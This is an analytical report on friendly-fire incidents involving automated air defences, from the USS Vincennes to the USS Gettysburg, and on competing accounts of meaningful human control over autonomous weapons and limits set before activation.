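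If a crew can approve shots at a mortar shell, which is usually in the air for less than a minute, speed alone shouldn't prevent it from approving a shot at one slow drone. The comparison is limited, however, because an operator can judge a mortar shell by its arc, as with the rockets Iron Dome intercepts, and because the crew faces only a few shells at a time, not a swarm.

Murray also questioned whether approval is necessary at all when the target is a machine, according to *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority*, a report from AUSA, the US Army's professional association. He told the same audience that a person must take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human. This would allow automatic fire at drones, but only if the system has correctly judged that nobody is aboard. Murray said that experimental recognition software was right about 98.8 per cent of the time, while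 the Army used to consider tank gunners ready for battle if they identified 80 per cent of vehicles on flash cards. If its mistakes were independent, software that accurate would identify fifty objects without an error only 55 per cent of the time. Drones in haze may also be harder to identify than tanks.

Inside Defense quotes Murray making a narrower claim, that people will be too slow for the engagement in some "nuanced cases". The arithmetic supports this when several fast missiles arrive at once, when four lasers face a dense raid, and when somebody has to identify everything in the beam before a microwave burst. A commander who wanted to show that it applies to a particular base would have to time each step in realistic exercises and find that loaded weapons were waiting for approval while hostile drones were within range.

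## What happened when people supervised automated air defences

Since the 1980s, American air defences have fired on an airliner, friendly jets and a friendly ship. Official inquiries into most of these cases describe what the crew saw, what they believed and roughly how long they had, which makes it possible to check the claim that people are too slow for the job.

### The USS Vincennes and Flight 655

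On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, the most advanced air defence at sea, but a person decided to fire. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. It flew towards the ship while the captain, William Rogers, was fighting a gun battle with Iranian speedboats.

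The crew first misidentified the aircraft. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, traces the mistake to a military IFF code that probably came from a fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The ship's equipment queried a set distance until an operator changed it by hand, and the operator had apparently left it set to the airfield. The operator therefore attributed the military code to the airliner, which was sending the correct civilian code, and announced an F-14 fighter. Another sailor checked the timetable but failed to find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the route crossed a time zone and the aircraft was 27 minutes late.

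Crew members then told Rogers that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although the ship's own radar showed it climbing. Cox blames a change of track number. Rogers asked about track 4474, the airliner's original number. By then the computer had switched the airliner to 4131, the number another ship was using for it, and had given 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. The answer Rogers received correctly described the jet instead of the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, a study that re-examines the data, treats the swap as only one possible explanation. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the recorded data.

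Rogers had less than five minutes from first hearing of the aircraft, according to Admiral William Crowe, then the highest-ranking US officer, who reviewed the investigation. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Crowe concluded that Rogers did not have time to clear up every ambiguity and had acted reasonably. The investigators wrote that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

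Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, had the same few minutes and identified the aircraft correctly. He had his crew point a missile radar at it to provoke a reaction. The aircraft did not react, gave off no signals typical of a fighter, and was climbing, so he judged it to be an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture. *Sides* was not in a gun battle, which made the judgement easier.

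The *Vincennes* also broadcast ten radio warnings, but none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. The ship had caused some of the time pressure itself by entering Iranian waters against standing orders. Crowe nevertheless put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The Aegis sensor data had been accurate, but Crowe recommended that the large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

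### A gun that fired at a decoy

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile towards a group of American and British ships. The battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that produces false radar echoes. On the frigate USS *Jarrett*, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, which was three to five kilometres away, but killed no one. The British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down the missile.

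This case best supports the claim that machines act too fast for people to correct them. A Phalanx of that period fired about 50 rounds a second, so four rounds took less than a tenth of a second. A sailor who saw the mistake at once and took one second to react would have stopped the gun only after it had fired about 50 rounds.

However, the crew could have prevented the accident earlier. They knew that a friendly ship was nearby and that ships under missile attack launch chaff. They could have kept the gun out of automatic mode or blocked it from firing in the *Missouri*'s direction. But either choice would have weakened the ship's last defence while a real missile was in the air.

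### Two friendly jets in 2003

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine stopped ballistic missiles, and two destroyed friendly jets, killing three airmen (Hawley, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, 2007).

The first jet was a British Tornado returning to its base in March. Patriot's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and its IFF transponder did not respond. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they fired. Britain's board of inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. It also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited, because its flight path was changing.

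The second accident came in April, while commanders were keeping the launchers on standby to prevent automatic fire. Radar interference made the system track a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. Near the supposed target, the interceptor switched on its seeker, which locked on to a US Navy F/A-18.

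A person therefore had control over the second shot and gave it up without realising it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, arguing that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this argument hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew for certain they had engaged a jet.

### What Hawley found among Patriot crews

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They traced the accidents to choices that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

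One result of those choices was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Crews who have never seen the software make a mistake have little reason to use part of their one minute to check for one. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had also encouraged a culture of firing early and trusting the system.

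Long quiet periods make checking harder. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay fully alert while they watch a system that nearly always works. An operator whose attention has faded loses track of which aircraft are nearby and has to work this out after the alarm. This may leave much less time to decide than the radar provides. If it takes 40 seconds of a 60-second window, only 20 remain for judging the target.

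Automation also erodes skill, because operators who leave most engagements to the software get less practice at handling them. They need that practice most when the software fails. Hawley concludes that greater automation often requires more training, but after 1991 the Army cut training and gave the work to less experienced crews. Training and tests rewarded crews for carrying out routine drills, which seldom included a false track or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. The Army's board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

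Hawley concludes that a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic, even with someone at the controls. The operator's approval then delays the system by a few seconds but is not a real check.

The study cannot show how much each of these factors contributed, because it looks back at two accidents without comparing the crews involved with crews that avoided accidents. Hawley also had a personal interest in the findings, having warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But a warning written 11 years before the accidents is better evidence than an explanation made afterwards, and a senior technician on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

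After the war the Army began teaching crews to question the software's classifications, and added checks before firing. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that operational tests still produced errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as scripted. The Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this removed Patriot from the fighting, because crews often have too little time to ask before a ballistic missile arrives.

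Hawley wants to keep the automation, because a large missile attack could overwhelm an operator who distrusts it and keeps intervening. Hawley would use difficult cases to teach crews when they should trust the software. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended more operator control of engagements and training that includes surprises.

### How Aegis crews work differently

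Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis to show that two organisations can use similar automation in very different ways. The Army relied on Patriot's automatic mode and left much of the responsibility to a small, often junior crew. The Navy taught its sailors to doubt the equipment and holds the captain responsible for each shot. An Aegis control room also has more people who can notice a mistake.

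This approach guards against a false classification that nobody questions, the error that destroyed the Tornado. It offers less protection when several people share a false belief. On the *Vincennes*, four people came to believe that the airliner was descending, and the investigators could not establish whether they had done so independently. Carlson, on the *Sides*, stayed silent because he trusted another ship's equipment, which was also a form of automation bias.

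The comparison is also limited because Patriot and Aegis defend against different threats in different airspace, and there is no public count of engagements in each mode to show which practice causes fewer accidents. In 2024 an Aegis crew made a mistake much like the Patriot mistakes of 2003, even though the captain decided to fire.

### The USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken them for cruise missiles like those the Houthis had fired at the ships that night. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

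The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, but the sailors on watch did not know it was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, a network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had dropped out for about three hours earlier in the evening. The crew had also reduced their radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and believed all friendly aircraft were back. The two returning jets appeared as "unknown", and because the crew thought the IFF was working, the lack of a friendly reply looked like evidence of an enemy.

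Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy published its findings. He alleges that one operator received a friendly IFF reply and that another recognised the jet from its radar signals. The second operator, he says, reported this with a button instead of by voice, and the message became stuck in the computer. The Navy has not confirmed that sequence, but one of its officers told reporters that other ships had the same IFF software problem. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

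The inquiry found that sailors across the group of ships "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). That finding combines what several people knew separately, so it does not mean that the *Gettysburg*'s captain had all the information. TWZ reports that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strike on Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to insufficient joint training, poor cohesion and sailors not challenging the decision forcefully enough.

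People were also slow to stop the shooting. One of the aircrew called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer on watch for the whole group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The second missile followed the first by about a minute, so the stop delay (the time between the first wrong engagement and the moment an order to stop takes effect) was too long to protect the second jet. A laser that needed five seconds per target could engage 60 objects in five minutes.

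### The losses over Kuwait and the Texas lasers

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three US F-15E jets went down over Kuwait, and all six aircrew survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most people suspected a Patriot and presented the losses as a warning about automated weapons.

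Other reporting suggests that a fighter pilot shot down the F-15s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. A TWZ article from March 2026 relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ adds that the visible damage and the survival of all the aircrew fit small air-to-air missiles better than most larger surface-to-air missiles.

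The sources are anonymous, but a fighter most likely caused the losses. CENTCOM said it was investigating, and no findings about automation appear to have been published by early December. The losses are therefore not good evidence about automated air defence, but they do show that a crowded sky and a drone attack can also mislead a person in a cockpit. On 4 December, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting" by a second US aircraft, according to a preliminary finding reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026).

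The two Texas laser cases of February 2026 each involved a single, slow target. A longer look might have spared the possible party balloon near El Paso, since a balloon drifts with the wind and a drone usually does not. It would have helped much less with the border agency's drone, because a drone's appearance seldom reveals its owner. The troops needed to know that the agency was flying, which requires coordination before the weapon is switched on.

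### Is speed the main danger?

The table sorts the cases by who fired, how long they had and what caused the error.

| Case | Who or what fired | Time to decide | Cause of the wrong identification | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Captain | Under five minutes | Crew misread accurate data | Gun battle; silence from *Sides* |
| *Missouri*, 1991 | Gun in automatic mode | Seconds at most | Gun locked on to a decoy | Friendly ship in the line of fire |
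| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew | About a minute | Software misclassified the jet; no IFF reply | Training in routine drills |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot in automatic mode | Short, but no published figure | Interference created a false track | Misunderstood order; poor training |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Captain | Enough, according to the inquiry | IFF faults that the crew did not know about | Poor coordination and joint training |
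| Balloon in Texas, 2026 | Border officials | No published figure | Possible balloon taken for a drone | Not established |
| Border agency drone, 2026 | Troops | No published figure | Owner unknown to the troops | No warning of the flight |

Every case involved a wrong identification, but only the *Missouri* case happened too fast for a person to intervene once the gun fired. Time pressure also contributed to the loss of Flight 655 and the two jets in 2003. It does not explain the mistake aboard the *Gettysburg* or the shooting down of the border agency's drone.

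An extra minute would probably have saved the Tornado, and it might have given the crew of the *Vincennes* time to check the altitude again or call air traffic control. However, that crew had already begun to read the data as signs of an attack, so they could have spent the minute finding more such signs. On the *Gettysburg*, an extra minute might have changed nothing without working IFF or a clear call from the carrier.

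A faster machine would not necessarily have prevented these accidents either. Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado, so automatic fire would only have shot it down sooner. On the *Gettysburg*, a program that fired automatically at anything approaching without a friendly reply would have made the crew's mistake sooner. Automation might have done better on the *Vincennes*, where the radar measured the altitude correctly, but only if the program gave the altitude more weight than the military code that the operator had wrongly entered.

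People also die when crews respond too slowly, and a rule that prevents either slow responses or mistaken attacks can make the other more likely. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The crew fired no shots in defence, and the ship's Phalanx was on standby. The Navy then told its captains that they need not wait to be shot at before firing. The *Vincennes* was operating under those revised rules a year later when it shot down Flight 655.

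Speed is therefore a main danger for close-in guns and ballistic missile defence. In the other cases, misidentification did more harm, and poor coordination or training often made it worse. This conclusion rests on a few cases, nearly all American, and on inquiries whose published versions omit some of the evidence.

### Successful interceptions and the missing error rate

Automated air defences have also saved many lives. Patriot stopped nine ballistic missiles in 2003, and Israel credits Iron Dome with intercepting thousands of rockets. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the *Gettysburg*'s accident. More than 30 US warships took part in that fighting, according to TWZ, and they shot down many drones and missiles. The number of fully automatic shots is not public.

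The 18 per cent figure for 2003 is an accurate count but a poor estimate of how often Patriot makes such mistakes. If the 11 engagements were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. They were not independent, because they all involved the same training and software.

The percentage also leaves out the friendly aircraft that Patriot did not fire at. The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were one million observations, Patriot destroyed one friendly jet for every 500,000 of them. A pilot would want to know this rate, but a commander deciding whether to trust an engagement needs the percentage.

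Errors that cause no damage are particularly hard to count. Hawley mentions reports of near misses with Patriot in 1991, but they are anecdotal. The US military's first statement about the *Gettysburg* mentioned only the jet it shot down. The near miss and the third targeted jet appeared a year later in the inquiry, many of whose conclusions were blacked out. First accounts can also be wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said that Flight 655 was diving outside its air corridor, but the investigators found that it was climbing inside it.

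Successes are uncertain too. The US Army initially claimed that Patriot had stopped most of the Iraqi missiles it engaged in 1991. GAO found in 1992 that the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead existed for only about 9 per cent of the engagements. The Army had not collected the data needed to tell whether the rest had succeeded or failed.

Nobody can tell from the published accidents alone whether a person at the controls makes a wrong shot more or less likely. To find out, an armed force would need to compare error rates under similar conditions when the system fires automatically and when a person approves each shot. That would require a record of every object the system tracked, its true identity, the system's mode and what the crew did.

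## What "meaningful human control" means

Most governments and campaigners who discuss autonomous weapons agree that people should keep some control over them. Since 2013, much of the argument over how much control is enough has been about the phrase "meaningful human control". Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* notes that there is still no consensus on the threshold.

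### Control over each attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the British campaign group Article 36. In 2011 a defence ministry paper called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and argued that this could be legal. But in March 2013 a minister promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that the promise meant little until the government said what the control consisted of. Someone always sets some parameters of a mission, so requiring only "human control" would rule out almost nothing.

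The group therefore called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the area, the aims, the weapon's effects and why any particular object has been suggested as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. As UNIDIR's *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward* points out, the phrase then spread without the words "over individual attacks", so people who use it may mean control over the weapon, over certain functions or over each attack.

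Meaningful human control depends heavily on what counts as one attack. Article 36 (2016) takes the term "attack" from the laws of war, which require people to judge each attack separately. One attack can strike several objects, but it must be limited in space and time, and a machine may not start another without a new human judgement. The group fears that armed forces will define "attack" so broadly that a single approval covers a whole day's operations. It also rejects the idea that pressing a "fire" button whenever a computer signals to do so amounts to control. It doesn't insist on the word "meaningful", since "sufficient" or "effective" would leave the same question open.

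Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, worked from the weapons that armed forces already use. They arrived at three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed force has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

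A statement from their think tank, CNAS (2015), adds that the tests must take place in a realistic operating environment. Their account is fairly permissive because it starts from existing weapons. In an article for Just Security, they argue that a definition that excludes weapons used for decades without controversy must have missed what is new about autonomy.

### Control without an operator at the trigger

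*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, adapted from philosophical work on free will. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The "tracing" condition requires that what the system did can always be traced to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understood the system and can answer for it. Neither condition requires anyone to operate the weapon when it fires.

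Checking the tracking condition means asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. If the commander would want to spare an ambulance, the system must behave differently when the vehicle is an ambulance. A weapon can meet this condition with nobody at the controls. Having an operator press the button doesn't guarantee that the condition is met, because what the operator cares about may make no difference to what the weapon hits.

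Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, doubt that one formula can fit every weapon. They argue that human control must catch failures before they lead to unlawful harm, make sure that someone is accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives, bodies and property to a moral agent. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels of control, they propose that by default a person must choose the target, unaided or from a list of suggestions.

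States could then agree on exceptions. A person's approval may be enough for a target that planners picked in advance, and a veto may be enough for a weapon that defends a place or vehicle with people in it. Amoroso and Tamburrini give Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German gun system MANTIS as examples of such defensive weapons. Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm are harder to predict and so need more control. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out the level of control at which nobody can approve or veto.

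Most decisions that lead to an attack come long before the last few seconds. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Ekelhof took part in military targeting courses and wargames and spoke to more than fifty practitioners. In NATO's six-phase targeting process, political leaders approve broad sets of targets, the commander turns their aims into tasks, and staff select and check individual targets before matching a weapon to each. Ekelhof reports that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. People exercise control throughout this process, and automating any part of it can strengthen or weaken that control.

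Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise the Dutch government's similar approach because planning helps little with targets that appear unexpectedly. This is a serious problem for air defence, where the attacker decides which targets appear and when. Planners can still decide where to put the weapon, what it protects and who tells the crew about friendly flights.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders write such decisions down in an "advance control directive". This would authorise a system to act on its own for a set period when events move too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. Devitt bases the idea on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. A commander would work through slowed-down simulations with lawyers and engineers, then sign a document that sets out the permitted missions,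 the expected conditions, the acceptable risks and who is responsible for what. The signature counts only if the commander acts freely, has the relevant facts and is capable of the task.

Devitt concedes that many studies have failed to link advance care directives to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways nobody discussed. The same could happen in an air raid. Devitt answers that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that an armed force can restrict it to situations the planners understood.

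### A ship's gun, a microwave burst and an airport laser

These accounts give different answers in practice. Take three cases:

- **Ship's gun.** The captain of a warship under attack switches a close-in gun to automatic mode for ten minutes. It fires at a missile seconds from the ship, and nobody approves the target.
- **Microwave burst.** An operator has checked 20 of 50 approaching drones and authorises one burst at all of them. One of the other 30 is a harmless survey drone that has strayed into the group.
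- **Airport laser.** An operator at a base beside a civil airport has a full minute to study one hostile drone and approves the shot. The base does not receive the airport's traffic data, and an airliner is descending behind the drone.

| Account | Ship's gun | Microwave burst | Airport laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Controlled, if the ten minutes count as one attack | Not controlled: nobody has looked at 30 of the objects | Not controlled: the operator lacks information about the area |
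| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled, if the captain understands the gun and its tests were realistic | Controlled, if evidence about the whole group makes the attack lawful | Not controlled, for the same reason |
| Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven | Controlled against a missile, doubtful against a decoy | Depends on whether the operator would have spared the harmless drone | Not controlled, unless something would stop the beam for an airliner |
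| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Controlled, as an agreed exception | Doubtful: it defends a base, but a veto comes too late | Not controlled: the operator cannot catch the failure |
| Ekelhof | Controlled, if the planning was sound | Depends on whether planners arranged to hear about civilian drones | Not controlled: the planning failed |
| Devitt | Controlled, if a directive covers it | Depends on what the directive says about unchecked drones | Not controlled: the commander lacked a vital fact |

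Only Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss one of these weapons by name, so the other entries apply each account's conditions to the case.

The gun largely meets these standards for human control, although it is the only one of the three that fires without a person approving the target. Under Article 36's account, this depends largely on limiting automatic mode to ten minutes. If the captain left it on for a week, the gun might fire in several separate attacks that nobody had considered. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception assumes that a person can veto the shot, but a sailor cannot stop the first burst at a missile seconds away, so in practice the gun then operates at the level they rule out.

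The accounts differ most on the microwave burst. Article 36 allows a single attack on 50 objects but expects the operator to know why the system suggested each one. Horowitz and Scharre require enough information to make the action lawful, and an informed decision can still turn out to be wrong about one drone. Under the tracking condition, the answer depends on the operator's priorities. If the operator would have fired even knowing about the survey drone, because the other 49 were about to hit a barracks, the weapon acted in line with the operator's reasons. If the operator would have waited, the weapon did not act in line with those reasons, because a microwave pulse cannot respond to differences between the drones in its beam.

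The laser fails under every account, even though its operator has the most time and looks at the target before firing. A data link to the airport would fix most of these failures. An automatic cut-off that stopped the beam when an aircraft came near its path could satisfy the tracking condition without involving the operator. Amoroso and Tamburrini might still object if software had picked the drone, because by default they require a person to choose the target near civilians.

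### The landmine objection

In every account that treats the ship's gun as under human control, a decision made before the target appears can count as control. By that standard, a landmine seems to be under control too. The soldiers who lay it choose the ground, know exactly how the fuse works and can record who gave the order. The mine then kills whoever steps on it, perhaps a child several years later. If those soldiers do not control whom the mine kills, it is hard to see how the captain controls what the gun hits.

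van Diggelen and colleagues try to separate machines that carry out a human decision from machines that make one. A guided torpedo carries out the decision its crew made at launch. A naval mine programmed to explode when it hears a certain type of ship is less clear, as is an unmanned vessel that attacks anything it classifies as a threat. They conclude that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has to interpret its orders. That test doesn't help with the landmine, which has no such freedom and is still a clear example of a weapon that nobody controls.

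One reply is that people cannot predict what a mine will do. The fuse is highly predictable, but Article 36 argues that predictability depends mostly on how a weapon interacts with its surroundings. A captain with a good radar picture can say fairly confidently what will approach the ship in the next ten minutes, while nobody can say who will cross a mined field over the next ten years.

Limits on area and time make this more precise. If harmless objects arrive at random, the number that a weapon can be expected to meet is:

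expected harmless objects = arrivals per hour × hours in operation

Suppose one harmless object a day enters the zone where the weapon would attack it. A gun left in automatic mode for ten minutes has a less than 1 per cent chance of encountering one, while a mine that lasts ten years would encounter about 3,650. Beside an airport where an aircraft passes every two minutes, a laser in automatic mode would encounter five in ten minutes. A time limit that works well at sea would therefore be almost useless near the airport.

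This reply implies that control is a matter of degree. A mine that disarmed itself after ten minutes, in a field that soldiers had just searched, would be about as controlled as the gun. Defenders of control in advance can accept that, but then they have to say how small the expected number must be. Article 36 says only that a larger area and a longer time mean less control when the surroundings are equally complex.

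The third reply is the power to stop. Soldiers who have laid a mine and left cannot stop it if a school opens nearby, but a captain can take the gun out of automatic mode as soon as a friendly helicopter takes off. Article 36 suggests that a weapon that operates for a long time may need timely intervention, because the information behind the original decision goes out of date. Stopping a weapon protects later targets but seldom the first, so control over a single microwave pulse depends entirely on what people knew and decided beforehand.

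The tracking condition perhaps best explains what is wrong with a landmine. The mine responds to weight and to nothing else its users care about. Phalanx responds to speed and course, which help identify a missile but are poor signs of who owns an aircraft. It therefore falls somewhere between a mine and a weapon that could recognise a friendly ship and hold its fire.

### Has air defence already lowered the standard?

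Bode and Watts argue that accepted practice is a bad guide to what control should be. In their view, armed forces have learned through decades of using automated air defences to treat a very small human role as normal. Designers gave one task after another to the machine, and operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Their remaining role was both minimal and "impossibly complex", because they had to find a rare error in a system they barely took part in. No government announced or publicly debated this standard, but Bode and Watts believe it now influences what negotiators regard as acceptable for newer weapons.

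Bode and Watts object to the usual exemption for air defences. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, considers systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome unproblematic because they operate within tight limits, fire at munitions and allow a person to override them. Bode and Watts answer that such limits cannot make up for an operator who is unable to judge the target. They would write three conditions into international law: the operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, must understand the situation, and must be able to question the system's choice. The operator should also be able to abort.

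The ship's gun would probably not meet these conditions, because nobody has time to question its choice of target. Horowitz and Scharre would take that as a sign that the conditions are too strict, while Bode and Watts would see it as evidence of how much the standard for human control has fallen.

The evidence for a lowered standard is mixed. Bode and Watts studied five failures, including the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. These cases show that operators can lose any real understanding of what they are shooting at, but a study of failures cannot show how often that happens. Showing that the practice changed what negotiators accept is even harder, because Bode and Watts themselves describe the standard as unspoken. Campaigners may have exempted air defences simply because these weapons mostly fire at objects with nobody aboard.

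### Human judgement or better outcomes?

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller disagrees with Bode and Watts, who want a ban wherever control has become meaningless. He argues that a ban makes sense only if the loss of control leads to more unnecessary deaths, and he thinks it will eventually lead to fewer. He also argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who, unlike real people in combat, sees clearly and reasons calmly.

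His most relevant evidence is a 1993 experiment with trained shipboard air-defence officers. They monitored incoming aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios and judged how threatening each one was, using radar emissions, airline timetables, radio messages and changes in height and speed. The officers paid too little attention to how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable each source was. The order in which the evidence arrived strongly affected their judgement, and they gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusion. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees.

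Heller adds that supervising a machine creates problems, including operators trusting it too much (automation bias) or too little. He expects faster weapons and swarms to make human control impossible. This is plausible for close-in guns and microwave weapons, but not for a base with a single laser, where the operator can keep up.

Heller supports replacing control with what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before a mission, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. They would do this with time to think, away from the noise and fear of combat.

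The 1993 experiment shows that people judge badly, but it did not test whether a machine would judge better. Certification also depends on people making good decisions in advance. Patriot's record suggests that being able to make those decisions calmly is not enough, since tests had exposed its misclassifications before the accidents of 2003. A certifier would also need error rates for people and machines that can be compared with each other, and these are still missing.

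Even someone who cares only about outcomes may have reason to keep a person involved. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that machine-learning systems can make bizarre mistakes that a person would easily notice. An operator with enough time and independent information could catch some of them, even if the machine is more accurate on average.

Others argue that human judgement matters even where it does not improve the result. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, held that the decision to use force is so grave that a person should make it afresh each time, even if a machine would be more accurate. The group Article 36 calls for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings" in every attack. It also argued in its 2013 paper that the laws of war get their force from people who could break them and repeatedly choose not to, a choice that a machine following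 its program does not make.

Heller replies that an autonomous weapon carries out rules that people gave it, so the people who chose the kinds of target made the decision to kill, not the weapon. He also thinks the picture of a soldier who looks at an enemy and shows mercy is out of date, because a bomber crew at 25,000 feet can't see anyone's face. His first point is persuasive when the rules describe the target closely. It is weaker when a rule covers something that nobody had considered attacking, such as the survey drone among the 50.

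The argument that human judgement is valuable in itself is weaker in air defence than elsewhere. Most targets are missiles and drones with nobody aboard, so a correct shot usually kills no one. The argument therefore applies mainly to mistakes, and it is not obvious that the passengers of Flight 655 were shown more respect because a captain made the decision. Accountability may be a better reason to involve a person, since a captain can explain the decision and answer for it.

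The two views clearly conflict only when human involvement makes the results worse. Suppose an automatic mode fires at one friendly aircraft in every 1,000 engagements, crews who approve each shot fire at two, and both stop the same number of attackers. Heller would choose the automatic mode. Anyone who values human judgement for its own sake would have to say whether keeping it justifies firing at one more friendly aircraft in every 1,000 engagements.

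## Limits set before the weapon is switched on

When a crew cannot judge each shot, people can still decide beforehand when the weapon may fire by itself and what it may fire at. The US manual on air and missile threats, *JP 3-01*, recommends that units develop, test and rehearse their responses before an attack, especially against ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to react.

### Who, what, where and for how long

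A commander can set six limits before anyone switches on the automatic mode: who may activate it, what kinds of object it may fire at, in which sector and height band, for how long, on what evidence, and after how many engagements it must pause. Negotiators have put similar limits into a draft international text on autonomous weapons.

Who should activate the weapon depends on the threat. In an example in *JP 3-01*, the lowest-level short-range units may decide to fire at drones and cruise missiles, and missile units at ballistic missiles, but decisions about enemy aircraft, which are the most likely to kill a pilot, normally stay with a sector commander or someone more senior. The manual uses "autonomous" to describe a unit that has lost all contact with its headquarters; the term does not refer to software.

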